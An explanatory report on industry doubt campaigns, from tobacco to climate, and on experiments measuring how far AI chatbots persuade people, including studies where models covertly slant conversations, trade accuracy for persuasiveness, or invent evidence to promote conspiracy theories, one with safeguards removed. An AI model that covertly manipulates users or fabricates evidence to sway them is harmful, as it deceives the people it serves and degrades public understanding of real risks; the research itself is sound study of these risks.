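# AI-generated persuasion and doubt campaigns about technical risks

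## What is a doubt campaign, and what did one require before AI?

A doubt campaign is an organised effort, by a party with something to lose, to make a risk look less certain than the evidence shows, usually to delay or weaken regulation. The best-known examples come from the tobacco industry, which disputed the link between smoking and lung cancer for more than forty years, and from fossil fuel companies and their allies, who disputed the causes and seriousness of climate change. These campaigns target technical risks, meaning dangers whose existence or size specialists have to establish. Most people cannot check the evidence themselves, so they rely on what experts, journalists and fellow citizens appear to think. Until recently, people wrote all of a campaign's letters, articles and reports, and someone usually had to pay them. AI systems can now write all of these, so it matters what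 else a campaign has to pay for.

Public health scholars more often use the term "manufactured doubt". Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, define it as the deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda, often for financial benefit. This definition covers lying and distortion, but it applies less well to a campaign that reports only true findings and omits the inconvenient ones, which can mislead just as badly.

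### How the tobacco companies built theirs

By the end of 1953, two studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer had alarmed American cigarette manufacturers. Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, invited the heads of the other leading firms to the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December. The executives decided to hire the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and split the cost, as Desikan recounts in *How Tobacco Companies Created the Disinformation Playbook* (2024). PBS's *A Council of War* quotes a memo Hill & Knowlton wrote the next day, in which the executives asked for a campaign "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". In a second memo, written on Christmas Eve, the firm's staff called the cancer findings "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that there was no way to "stop people from being interested in their health".

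John W. Hill, who led the firm, distrusted advertising as an answer because, as the historian Allan Brandt explains in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, advertisers are self-interested by definition. The industry needed to borrow science's reputation for disinterestedness. Hill and his colleagues also dismissed personal attacks on researchers and blanket assurances of safety as shortsighted. Instead, he had his staff find scientists who already doubted the link, especially critics of statistical methods and people with other theories about the cause of cancer. Many of these scientists presumably believed what they said, and Hill made their views more prominent than their share of the field.

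The tobacco companies opened their campaign with an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It appeared on 4 January 1954, ran in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million readers. In it, the companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to pay for objective research by scientists of "unimpeachable integrity". A new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, was to distribute the money.

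Much of what is known about the following decades comes from the US government's racketeering lawsuit against the companies. After a nine-month trial, the court ruled against the companies in 2006 and set out more than 4,000 findings of fact. The Department of Justice summarised the findings in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, its brief to the Supreme Court. The brief argues the government's side, but the companies had told the appeal judges through their lawyer that they were not challenging any finding of fact.

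According to those findings, the Frank Statement set out the position the industry held for more than forty years, that it was an "open question" whether smoking caused disease and that more research was needed. The companies had by then already documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke. A senior Philip Morris executive later said the purpose was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". The companies also agreed at the outset that none of them would advertise its own brand as less risky than the others, since even one company doing so would have implied that smoking was harmful.

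The tobacco companies built a network of organisations around this position. They financed studies through the research committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research, and through "Lawyers' Special Accounts". Their lawyers directed these studies with the aim of getting favourable results. The companies spent more than $600 million on the Tobacco Institute, which put out press releases, pamphlets and advertisements denying the harm. The Council and the Institute were visibly connected to tobacco, but the Center for Indoor Air Research did not disclose its connection in its influential papers on second-hand smoke. Indoor Air International presented itself as a learned society, but Philip Morris and British American Tobacco funded it. The industry's law firm, Covington & Burling, ran it and processed the bills so that none led back to a cigarette company.

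Some of this had been done before. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that sugar producers set up a foundation in 1943 to fund research favorable to the industry. In 1954, the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett.

The phrase that later gave the strategy its name, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 document written at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. It argued that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, an entry in a wiki on corporate public relations, the document proposed adding defensive text about health to cigarette advertisements, and its likely author was a brand marketing supervisor. Three years later Fred Panzer, a publicist at the Tobacco Institute, described the strategy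 more carefully in a memo to the institute's president, which SourceWatch reproduces. He wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had been "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Doubt campaigns are hard to refute largely because they avoid flat denials, which evidence can defeat, and instead call for more research, as any honest scientist might.

The effect of the doubt is harder to measure. Goldberg and Vandenberg treat a tactic as effective if all the organisations they studied used it, but common use only shows that campaigners believed in it. Landman and Glantz (2009) offer a firmer measure, the length of a regulatory delay. Philip Morris used what it called a "sand in the gears" strategy to delay the US Environmental Protection Agency's risk assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992. But the strategy relied on political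 and administrative means, so the delay is poor evidence that anybody's opinion changed.

### The same method applied to climate change

The method reached the climate debate partly through people who had already used it for other industries. E. Bruce Harrison began his public relations career fighting Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* for the chemical industry, and later worked for the tobacco and oil industries. The climate newsroom Drilled says that in the 1980s and 1990s he promoted the message that industry was already dealing with the greenhouse effect and could manage without regulation. Drilled also credits the historian Naomi Oreskes with finding scientists who had worked first for tobacco and then for oil.

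A think tank could play much the same role as the tobacco committee. The Marshall Institute's staff were physicists who had made their careers in the Cold War, and its private funding often came from fossil fuel shell companies or other think tanks. The institute gave the federal government a report that blamed the sun for rising temperatures. According to Goldberg and Vandenberg, the report's charts showed the data that supported this explanation and omitted the data that did not, and cabinet members praised the report.

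Climate doubt campaigns also disputed a wider range of claims. Drilled distinguishes denial (the Earth is not warming) from deflection (it is warming, but volcanoes are to blame) and delay (the problem is real, but there is plenty of time). As the evidence grows, a campaigner can move from one to the next while still arguing that regulation should wait.

### What a campaign had to buy

Goldberg and Vandenberg counted 28 tactics across five cases: the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute with its associated scientists. They concluded that financial power is essential to manufacturing doubt. The money pays for experts, ghostwriters, public relations firms, and conference venues and speakers. These expenses fall into a fairly small number of categories, and the share that goes to writing varies widely among them.

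| What the campaign bought | Example | How much of it is writing |
|---|---|---|
| Credentialed experts | A professor's testimony at a hearing | Little. The fee buys a name, a qualification and a willingness to appear |
| Studies | Research that company lawyers directed | Some. Experiments need laboratories and subjects, but reviews, critiques and letters to journals are mostly text |
| Writers | Ghostwritten reports, pamphlets, press releases | Nearly all |
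| Front groups | Indoor Air International | Some. Newsletters and mission statements are text, while officers and a bank account are not |
| Apparent citizens | Hired "ringers" posing as lay people | Nearly all if the citizen exists only on paper, little if someone has to turn up |
| Publicity | Space in 448 newspapers | Little. The copy is cheap beside the space |
| Secrecy | Billing through a law firm | Almost none |

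A few of the prices for this work are still known. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes the academic J. J. Boddewyn's dealings with the industry. An internal Philip Morris memo requested $6,000 for him to prepare a report of 25 to 50 pages, or $120 to $240 a page, that would, among other things, refute the claim that Marlboro's marketing was aimed at children. He also agreed to testify before a select committee on behalf of New Zealand's Tobacco Institute for $10,000 plus travel, including business-class flights. Both fees were at least partly for his name, since the testimony required hardly any writing and an anonymous rebuttal as long as the report would have been worth much less to Philip Morris.

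A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, changes the price of producing a campaign's pages. Developers train an LLM on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It writes by repeatedly making such a prediction and adding the result to the text. Further training, partly on people's ratings of its answers, teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Because the training text includes scientific papers, legal filings, newspaper columns and letters of complaint, a user can ask for the same argument in any of these forms, in the voice of a toxicologist or a worried parent, and in as many versions as they like. This process does not guarantee that the text is true or that its apparent author exists. Many LLMs can also search the web and operate other software, so a user can have one look up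 a proposed rule, draft an objection and fill in the form. However, an LLM holds no academic post that could lend a campaign credibility, and it cannot supply genuine results from a clinical trial that never took place.

### Synthetic text, false identity and hidden sponsorship

Astroturfing means presenting a sponsored campaign as the independent view of ordinary people. The word goes back to a story about the Texan senator Lloyd Bentsen, who received many letters in 1985 opposing his plan to raise taxes on alcohol. He reportedly said that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of synthetic grass. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) repeats the story without vouching for it and considers who produced the letters. The alcohol lobby may have written and posted them itself, paid others to do so, or drafted letters that real citizens then signed.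 In the last case, every signature would have been genuine, but the senator could not have seen who organised the campaign.

Such a letter can have synthetic text, a false identity or hidden sponsorship, and each can occur without the others. The text is synthetic if an AI system wrote it, whoever sends it. The identity is false if the letter is sent in the name of someone who does not exist or did not agree to it. The sponsorship is hidden if whoever paid for the letter is concealed or hard to notice. News reports often combine the three under a phrase like "AI astroturfing".

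If a nurse uses an LLM to draft her comment on a hospital regulation, corrects it, and signs it with her own name, the text is synthetic but not deceptive. Friends of Glass, one of the cases that Alloing and colleagues analyse, has real supporters but a hidden sponsor. It presents itself as a movement of European citizens in favour of glass packaging, but a public relations agency working for the glass bottle industry runs it, and neither its website nor its Facebook page makes this explicit. The same article describes tweets supporting Amazon's campaign against unionisation, supposedly from the company's employees. The sponsor was visible in that case, but it was doubtful whether the tweets came from real employees.

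Alloing and colleagues classify such cases on two axes, the openness of the sponsor and the authenticity of the public. They count a public as inauthentic not only when people use false identities but also when real people conceal a sponsor's role, as did the employees whom the Canadian telecommunications company Bell encouraged to post favourable comments on its own apps in 2014. Neither axis covers who or what wrote the words, which mattered less when the writer was always a person.

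Campaigners have long combined these deceptions without computers, in material that even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not have flagged. In 1968 the magazine *True* published an article by Stanley Frank that cast doubt on the case against cigarettes. Five manufacturers bought and mailed about 450,000 reprints, and cigarette companies paid for most of a newspaper advertising campaign that looked like the magazine's own promotion. Soon afterwards the *National Enquirer* ran "Cigarette Cancer Link Is Bunk", a second article by Frank, under the pseudonym Charles Golden.

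### Telling manufactured doubt from honest dissent

Honest and dishonest doubt differ in how people handle evidence. Knowing who wrote an article, who they really are and who paid them doesn't settle whether the doubt is honest, because a company scientist can declare her salary and still sign a misleading article, and an anonymous critic can be right. The tobacco record suggests four things to look for in how people handle evidence.

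A doubt campaign needs a conclusion that someone has fixed in advance. The executives at the Plaza Hotel wanted a wholly favourable campaign before their committee had funded a single study, and lawyers later directed research towards the results they needed. An honest investigator may also start with a hunch, or even a strong conviction, but lets the study come out against it.

Concealed funding is another feature of doubt campaigns. The tobacco companies cited scientists they had paid as though the work were disinterested, which deprived readers of a reason to check it more closely. Industry funding does not make a finding false, and a great deal of sound research has a commercial sponsor.

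A third is withholding unfavourable results. The trial court found that the companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents. Outsiders can rarely see this directly, but they can sometimes find signs of it in published work. Tobacco in Australia, a reference work on smoking, cites a 2017 review of tobacco papers in one toxicology journal. Of the papers with industry-affiliated authors, 76% drew conclusions that served the industry and none drew unfavourable ones. Such a one-sided record suggests selection, but the count cannot show whether it happened when choosing questions, analysing data or deciding what to publish.

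The last sign of a doubt campaign is that no evidence would change its position. In 1953 a statistician could reasonably distrust studies that asked cancer patients about their past smoking, and could have asked for one that followed smokers and non-smokers over time. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had begun such a study among British doctors in 1951, and published results in 1954. An honest sceptic then had reason to shift their view, or at least to say what evidence was still missing. The tobacco industry called the question open for another four decades. *Doubt Is Their Product* (Gilbert, 2009), a review of David Michaels's book of the same name, describes the general tactic, in which business interests press for every remaining uncertainty to be explored before any policy decision. Nobody can meet that demand, because research always leaves some uncertainty.

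These signs distinguish manufactured doubt from honest criticism better than a list of tactics does. In all five of Goldberg and Vandenberg's cases, organisations attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used hyperbolic language and sought influence over government. Goldberg and Vandenberg regard this combination as the strongest indication of manufactured doubt. But only misrepresenting data is wrong in itself, and environmental groups routinely do most of the others. Goldberg and Vandenberg concede that some of the tactics have legitimate uses and that judging a case takes expert knowledge. They also chose organisations already notorious for manufacturing doubt and had no comparison group of honest critics, so their list does not establish how often honest critics use the same tactics.

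People can use the charge of doubt-mongering to silence critics who are sincere and sometimes right. Industry has used a similar charge, that protesters are paid actors. Drilled lists this accusation among the standard techniques of corporate publicity and traces it to Ivy Lee, an early publicist, who accused the union organiser Mother Jones of bringing in paid protesters during the Ludlow miners' strike of 1914.

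The charge also turns up in ordinary scientific disputes. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* attacks a Canadian trial of breast cancer screening whose results count against screening women in their forties. It argues that the trial was badly run, which is a normal scientific complaint that readers can assess. It then compares people who still cite the trial with the tobacco industry, introducing the comparison with the remark that one can "certainly speculate" about a strong motivation. Speculation about motive meets none of the four criteria. A doctor who reads the trial differently, takes no concealed money and can say what result would change her mind is a dissenter, even if she is mistaken.

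The American courts made a similar distinction. When the tobacco companies claimed free speech protection, the appeal court answered that it was not dealing with "accidental falsehoods, or sincere attempts to persuade". It held the companies liable because their executives knew the statements were false and meant to deceive. This standard is demanding and fair for a charge of fraud, but the proof tends to arrive very late. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) dates the first leak of secret tobacco papers to 1994 and the release of millions more to a legal settlement in 1998, more than forty years after the Plaza meeting.

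So the objection has force while a controversy is unresolved. Someone who called the Tobacco Industry Research Committee a doubt campaign in 1960 would have been right but could not have proved it. The same accusation against a statistician who sincerely objected to the early studies would have been unjust, but might have sounded just as plausible. Outsiders can still ask both sides who paid for their work, whether all the results are public, and what finding would change their minds. A refusal to answer is a reason for suspicion but does not refute the argument, which someone still has to check against the evidence.

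## How far can AI change people's minds, and for how long?

Historians know more about what tobacco companies spent on spreading doubt than about how many people it convinced. Researchers can measure the effect of AI-written arguments more directly, through experiments that randomly assign who sees them. In these experiments, AI systems have shifted opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale in a single sitting, more than skilled human persuaders managed in the same setting. Most of the shift fades within months, though, and it depends on people giving their attention to an argument they might never seek out in ordinary life.

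### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, such as a policy proposal, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to one of two groups. The treatment group talks to an AI system instructed to argue for the statement, and the control group has no such conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again. If the treatment group's final average is 58 and the control group's is 50, the effect is 8 percentage points (pp).

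The control group matters because people often give a slightly different answer when a survey repeats a question, even if nobody has argued with them in between. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the argument is the only systematic difference between them. An effect of 8 percentage points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points or that one person in ten moved by 80, so it does not show that 8% of people changed sides.

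### What makes an AI system more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of experiments. The team, based largely at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the University of Oxford, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 LLMs, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted an average of nine minutes and about seven exchanges, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

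The researchers varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person. Each gain is easiest to judge when compared with the effect it added to.

| What the researchers changed | Gain | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training (a projection) | +1.59 pp | 10.6 pp |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | +2.32 pp | 7.3 pp |
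| The same method, commercial models | +0.63 pp | 9.8 pp |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | +2.29 pp | 8.3 pp |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | +0.43 pp | 8.5 pp |

Larger models were more persuasive, but what developers did after the initial training could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, about the same size and released some months apart, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 percentage points, more than the 3.19 points the researchers projected from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

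To make open models more persuasive, the researchers first trained them to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations, but this made no reliable difference. They got better results by training a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. This made a small version of Meta's open model Llama at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. Small open models can often run on a laptop, where no AI company can refuse a request, so a campaign with a small budget could use the same method.

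Fears about AI persuasion have often centred on tailoring messages to individuals, especially since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have targeted voters individually in 2016. Hackenburg's team tried three ways of tailoring. All three used people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and two also used details such as age, gender and party. None increased the persuasive effect by more than 1 percentage point. This suggests that people respond to much the same arguments, and that a campaign would be almost as persuasive if it sent everyone the same one.

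The instruction to use facts persuaded people more than the other seven instructions the researchers compared. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, which relies on listening and shared experience, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The researchers also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in effect across all conditions, and for 75% among models that had their developers' own training.

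These figures are weaker evidence of cause than the effects in the table, because the researchers randomised the instructions, and an instruction that produces more claims may also change the conversation in other ways. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, comes closer to a direct test. It found that AI was much less persuasive when its instructions ruled out evidence and reasoned counterargument. Telling the AI to be brief cut the number of claims per conversation from 26.2 to 17.7 but did not detectably make it less persuasive. Facts therefore seem necessary for a large effect, but the benefit of adding more of them is less certain.

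### Persuasion and accuracy

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. An AI fact-checker with web search, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 study as accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the earlier GPT-4o version, but the share of its claims rated accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers told the March version to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

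Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect if a campaigner combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions. It rose to 15.9 percentage points, and to 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Such a system made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with a study average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

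The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell slightly and its persuasiveness did not rise. Across the whole study, inaccurate claims had no extra effect after controlling for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce many supporting facts runs out of accurate ones. A campaigner with enough true findings to choose from would lose no persuasiveness by avoiding false ones, so sharing true findings selectively is a practical alternative to lying.

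### What a written message achieves beside a conversation

Doubt campaigns have mostly used one-way text, such as advertisements, pamphlets, reports and letters. The 2025 study therefore had some participants only read a 200-word message. A message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 pp, while a conversation with it moved opinion by about 9.0 pp, a difference of 2.94 pp. For the later GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 pp and about 10.5 pp, a difference of 3.60 pp.

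The written message thus had about two thirds of the conversation's effect. One of the published numbers is slightly off, because the paper also describes GPT-4o's conversations as 41% more persuasive than its message, which would imply a message effect of about 7.2 percentage points, or about 71% of the conversation's effect.

A 200-word message takes about a minute to read, yet it had most of the effect of a nine-minute conversation. The advantage of conversation may be even smaller. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction with an AI nor tailoring had much more effect than a single generic message. Conversation probably does help, since Hackenburg's team found a clear difference in a far larger sample, but both studies found that static text persuades people.

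These comparisons are with no message at all, so they cannot show that AI is more persuasive than a human writer. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI systems were on average about as persuasive as humans, with wide variation between studies. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

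### AI against debaters and canvassers

Crowd workers have little skill at persuasion or reason to try, so comparing AI with them gives only weak evidence about whether it could replace the professionals a campaign hires. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with much stronger opponents. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

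AI beat every group, including the debaters and the canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

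| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness hardly changed, and they remained 4.1 percentage points behind the AI.

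The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed in one condition. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI without these limits produced 294 words in less than a second. With the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the difference between it and the debaters was 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way.

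This result supports the 2025 finding about information density, as do the participants' own ratings. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, and their ratings of how well understood they felt by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy, since the share of false claims they had read was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

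The study's design limits how far the speed result applies to doubt campaigns. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-written text, so human persuaders had to compose every reply on the spot. Outside the laboratory, a canvasser can paste in prepared answers, and a publicist has days to fill a pamphlet with claims. AI's advantage in live conversation therefore can't be used to predict its advantage in print, where a human writer's typing speed hardly matters.

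The last of the four experiments measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The effect therefore extends beyond survey answers, although giving away part of an unexpected bonus is much easier than, for example, opposing a rule in public.

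### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people answered, between five and ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 pp. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

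The effect in the 2025 study looked more durable because the follow-up came sooner. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift, or three or four points out of nine or ten. Participants in the 2026 study retained about a seventh of their original shift after five to ten months.

The effect on opinions does not seem to fade at a steady rate. If it shrank by 60% every month, about 1% would remain after five months and practically nothing after ten. The later figure suggests that most of the loss comes early and a small part lasts. This inference is rough because the two studies used different models and participants, and the true effect at the later follow-up could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Still, a lasting effect makes it unlikely that participants were merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

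Whether such fading matters depends on a campaign's goal. An opinion that lasts a month may be enough to influence a government consultation or a legislative vote, which can be over within weeks. But keeping a question open for decades, as the tobacco companies did, requires repetition. The 2026 experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people get used to them.

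### Eight weeks of covert argument

An experiment outside the usual survey setting gives a much lower estimate of AI's persuasive effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and gave them a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group had an unmodified chatbot. The third also had the unmodified chatbot, then a single conversation in which the AI openly argued its case.

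Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers differ. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a two-answer policy question, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people choosing an answer. The 21 points can't be compared with the 12.9 points in Hackenburg's experiments, which used a 0 to 100 scale.

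The covert effect may have been small because people seldom raised the policy, or because a slant worked into an answer about something else is a weak form of argument, among other possible reasons. If the first reason is right, the effect might be larger on a subject that users often ask about, such as the safety of a medicine, because a covertly slanted chatbot would have many more chances to argue. An outside sponsor would also need the cooperation of whoever runs the chatbot, or would have to attract users to its own.

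Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is a good reason not to apply the larger figure to a whole electorate. The smaller one still deserves some attention, because the most popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. If a covertly slanted chatbot really did move all its users by 1 point, the total effect would equal moving about one in twenty of them by 21 points.

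### What paid participants can show about a real campaign

Most of the participants in Hackenburg's experiments came through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. They had agreed to read and reply, which is the hardest thing for a campaign to get people to do. A campaign's effect on a population depends on how many people it reaches and how far it moves each of them. If one adult in a hundred held a conversation like those in the 2026 study, an effect of 12.9 pp on each of them would move average opinion by 0.13 pp, and by about 0.02 pp once the effect had faded to 1.9 pp.

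Experiments with paid participants can still establish that an argument caused a change, and they are fairly good at showing which methods work better. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) note that effects among crowd workers tend to correlate strongly with effects in nationally representative samples. Their results did not change substantially when they reweighted their participants to match the British census by age, sex and education. This is stronger evidence for ranking facts above tailoring than for any specific estimate of how many points opinions shift.

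Whether anything similar is happening outside experiments is disputed. Tadepalli argues that if AI were superhuman at persuasion in practice, some campaign or intelligence agency would have used it with visible results by now, and that there is no evidence of this. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI systems can persuade but expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve. The lack of evidence counts against very large effects but much less against small ones, because a shift of a point or two would be hard to separate from everything else that affects public opinion.

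The experiments also leave out much of what a doubt campaign buys. Participants argued with a stranger and had no credentialed expert or paying sponsor to consider. Hackenburg's team did not vary who appeared to be speaking or who was paying, so their results cannot show what a false identity or hidden sponsorship would add to the effect of synthetic text. Public disputes over regulation also often have an organised opponent who replies the next day, and the experiments had none.

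The experiments mostly used policy issues, on which people can hold a view without much specialist knowledge. People may be more open to AI persuasion about technical risks. In the 2026 study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 percentage points among participants who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But a doubt campaign may not need to persuade the public, as when Philip Morris delayed the second-hand smoke assessment. None of these experiments tested whether AI can change the mind of an official whose job is to weigh the evidence.

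## Can AI make people doubt what is true as easily as it corrects them?

On average, AI can make people doubt what is true as easily as it corrects them if it is allowed to invent evidence and the listener is undecided. When it has to argue accurately, it corrects false beliefs much better than it spreads them. The political persuasion experiments could not settle this question because on most policy issues neither side is simply true or false. A doubt campaign might be at a disadvantage because it argues against something the evidence supports.

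Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, set out two hypotheses. The first is that true claims are more persuasive because they have more and better evidence behind them, and people can tell strong arguments from weak ones. If AI makes arguments almost effortless to produce, their quality decides the outcome, and true claims should persuade more people. The second is that people cannot check claims in the middle of a conversation, so any dense supply of apparent facts persuades equally well. A liar might even be more persuasive, because a liar can invent whatever facts would be most convincing.

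### Correcting conspiracy theories

Evidence that AI can correct false beliefs came first. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, using evidence that addressed each person's reasons. The two experiments included 2,044 believers, some of whom discussed an unrelated topic as a control group. The conversations about the conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

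In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about this paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. They deposited corrected data that September, and the reduction is still about 20%. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

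In the follow-up experiments in *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 10.9 points after an ordinary conversation, but by only 3.8 points when the AI could not use evidence or reasoned argument. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. A single written message tailored to the person had about 79% of the effect of a conversation. But the AI argued for the better-supported side in all these experiments, so they cannot show whether the evidence worked because it was true or because it sounded like evidence.

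### The same AI arguing both ways

To separate the two hypotheses, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues randomly assigned AI systems to argue for or against a conspiracy theory. They first asked American adults to name a theory they were unsure about, and kept only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. After this and other exclusions, 3,996 people remained in the analysis. Starting with undecided people made the two groups comparable, since committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many other ways. An AI fact-checker with web access classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

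The team ran four experiments. Except where the table says otherwise, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence.

| AI system | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
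| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

In the first two experiments, the effects in the two directions were too close to tell apart. The margins of error allow for the truth having an advantage of up to about 1 point in the first and 3.6 points in the second. These results favour the second hypothesis, that apparent facts are enough. But lying more did not clearly help. Of the three newer systems in the table, Claude had the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most, although three systems are too few to establish a pattern.

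Participants in the first experiment also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the correcting AI) and said it gave them more new information. One likely reason is that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the misleading AI agreed with them and the correcting AI did not. A campaign disputing a danger that its readers already accept would not have this advantage.

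### Small doubts and large corrections

The averages don't show how differently the two kinds of argument moved people. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for the theory more often produced small shifts, leaving many people thinking it might have some truth to it. The corrections led a smaller number to abandon their theory almost entirely.

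A doubt campaign can work with smaller shifts in belief than a movement that wants committed followers. The tobacco companies needed smokers to believe only that the safety of cigarettes was an open question, not that cigarettes were safe. Someone who goes from fairly sure to not quite sure that a chemical is dangerous may prefer to wait for more research before supporting a ban. Costello and colleagues did not measure support for any regulation, so the size of the shift needed to change a person's view of a rule remains unknown.

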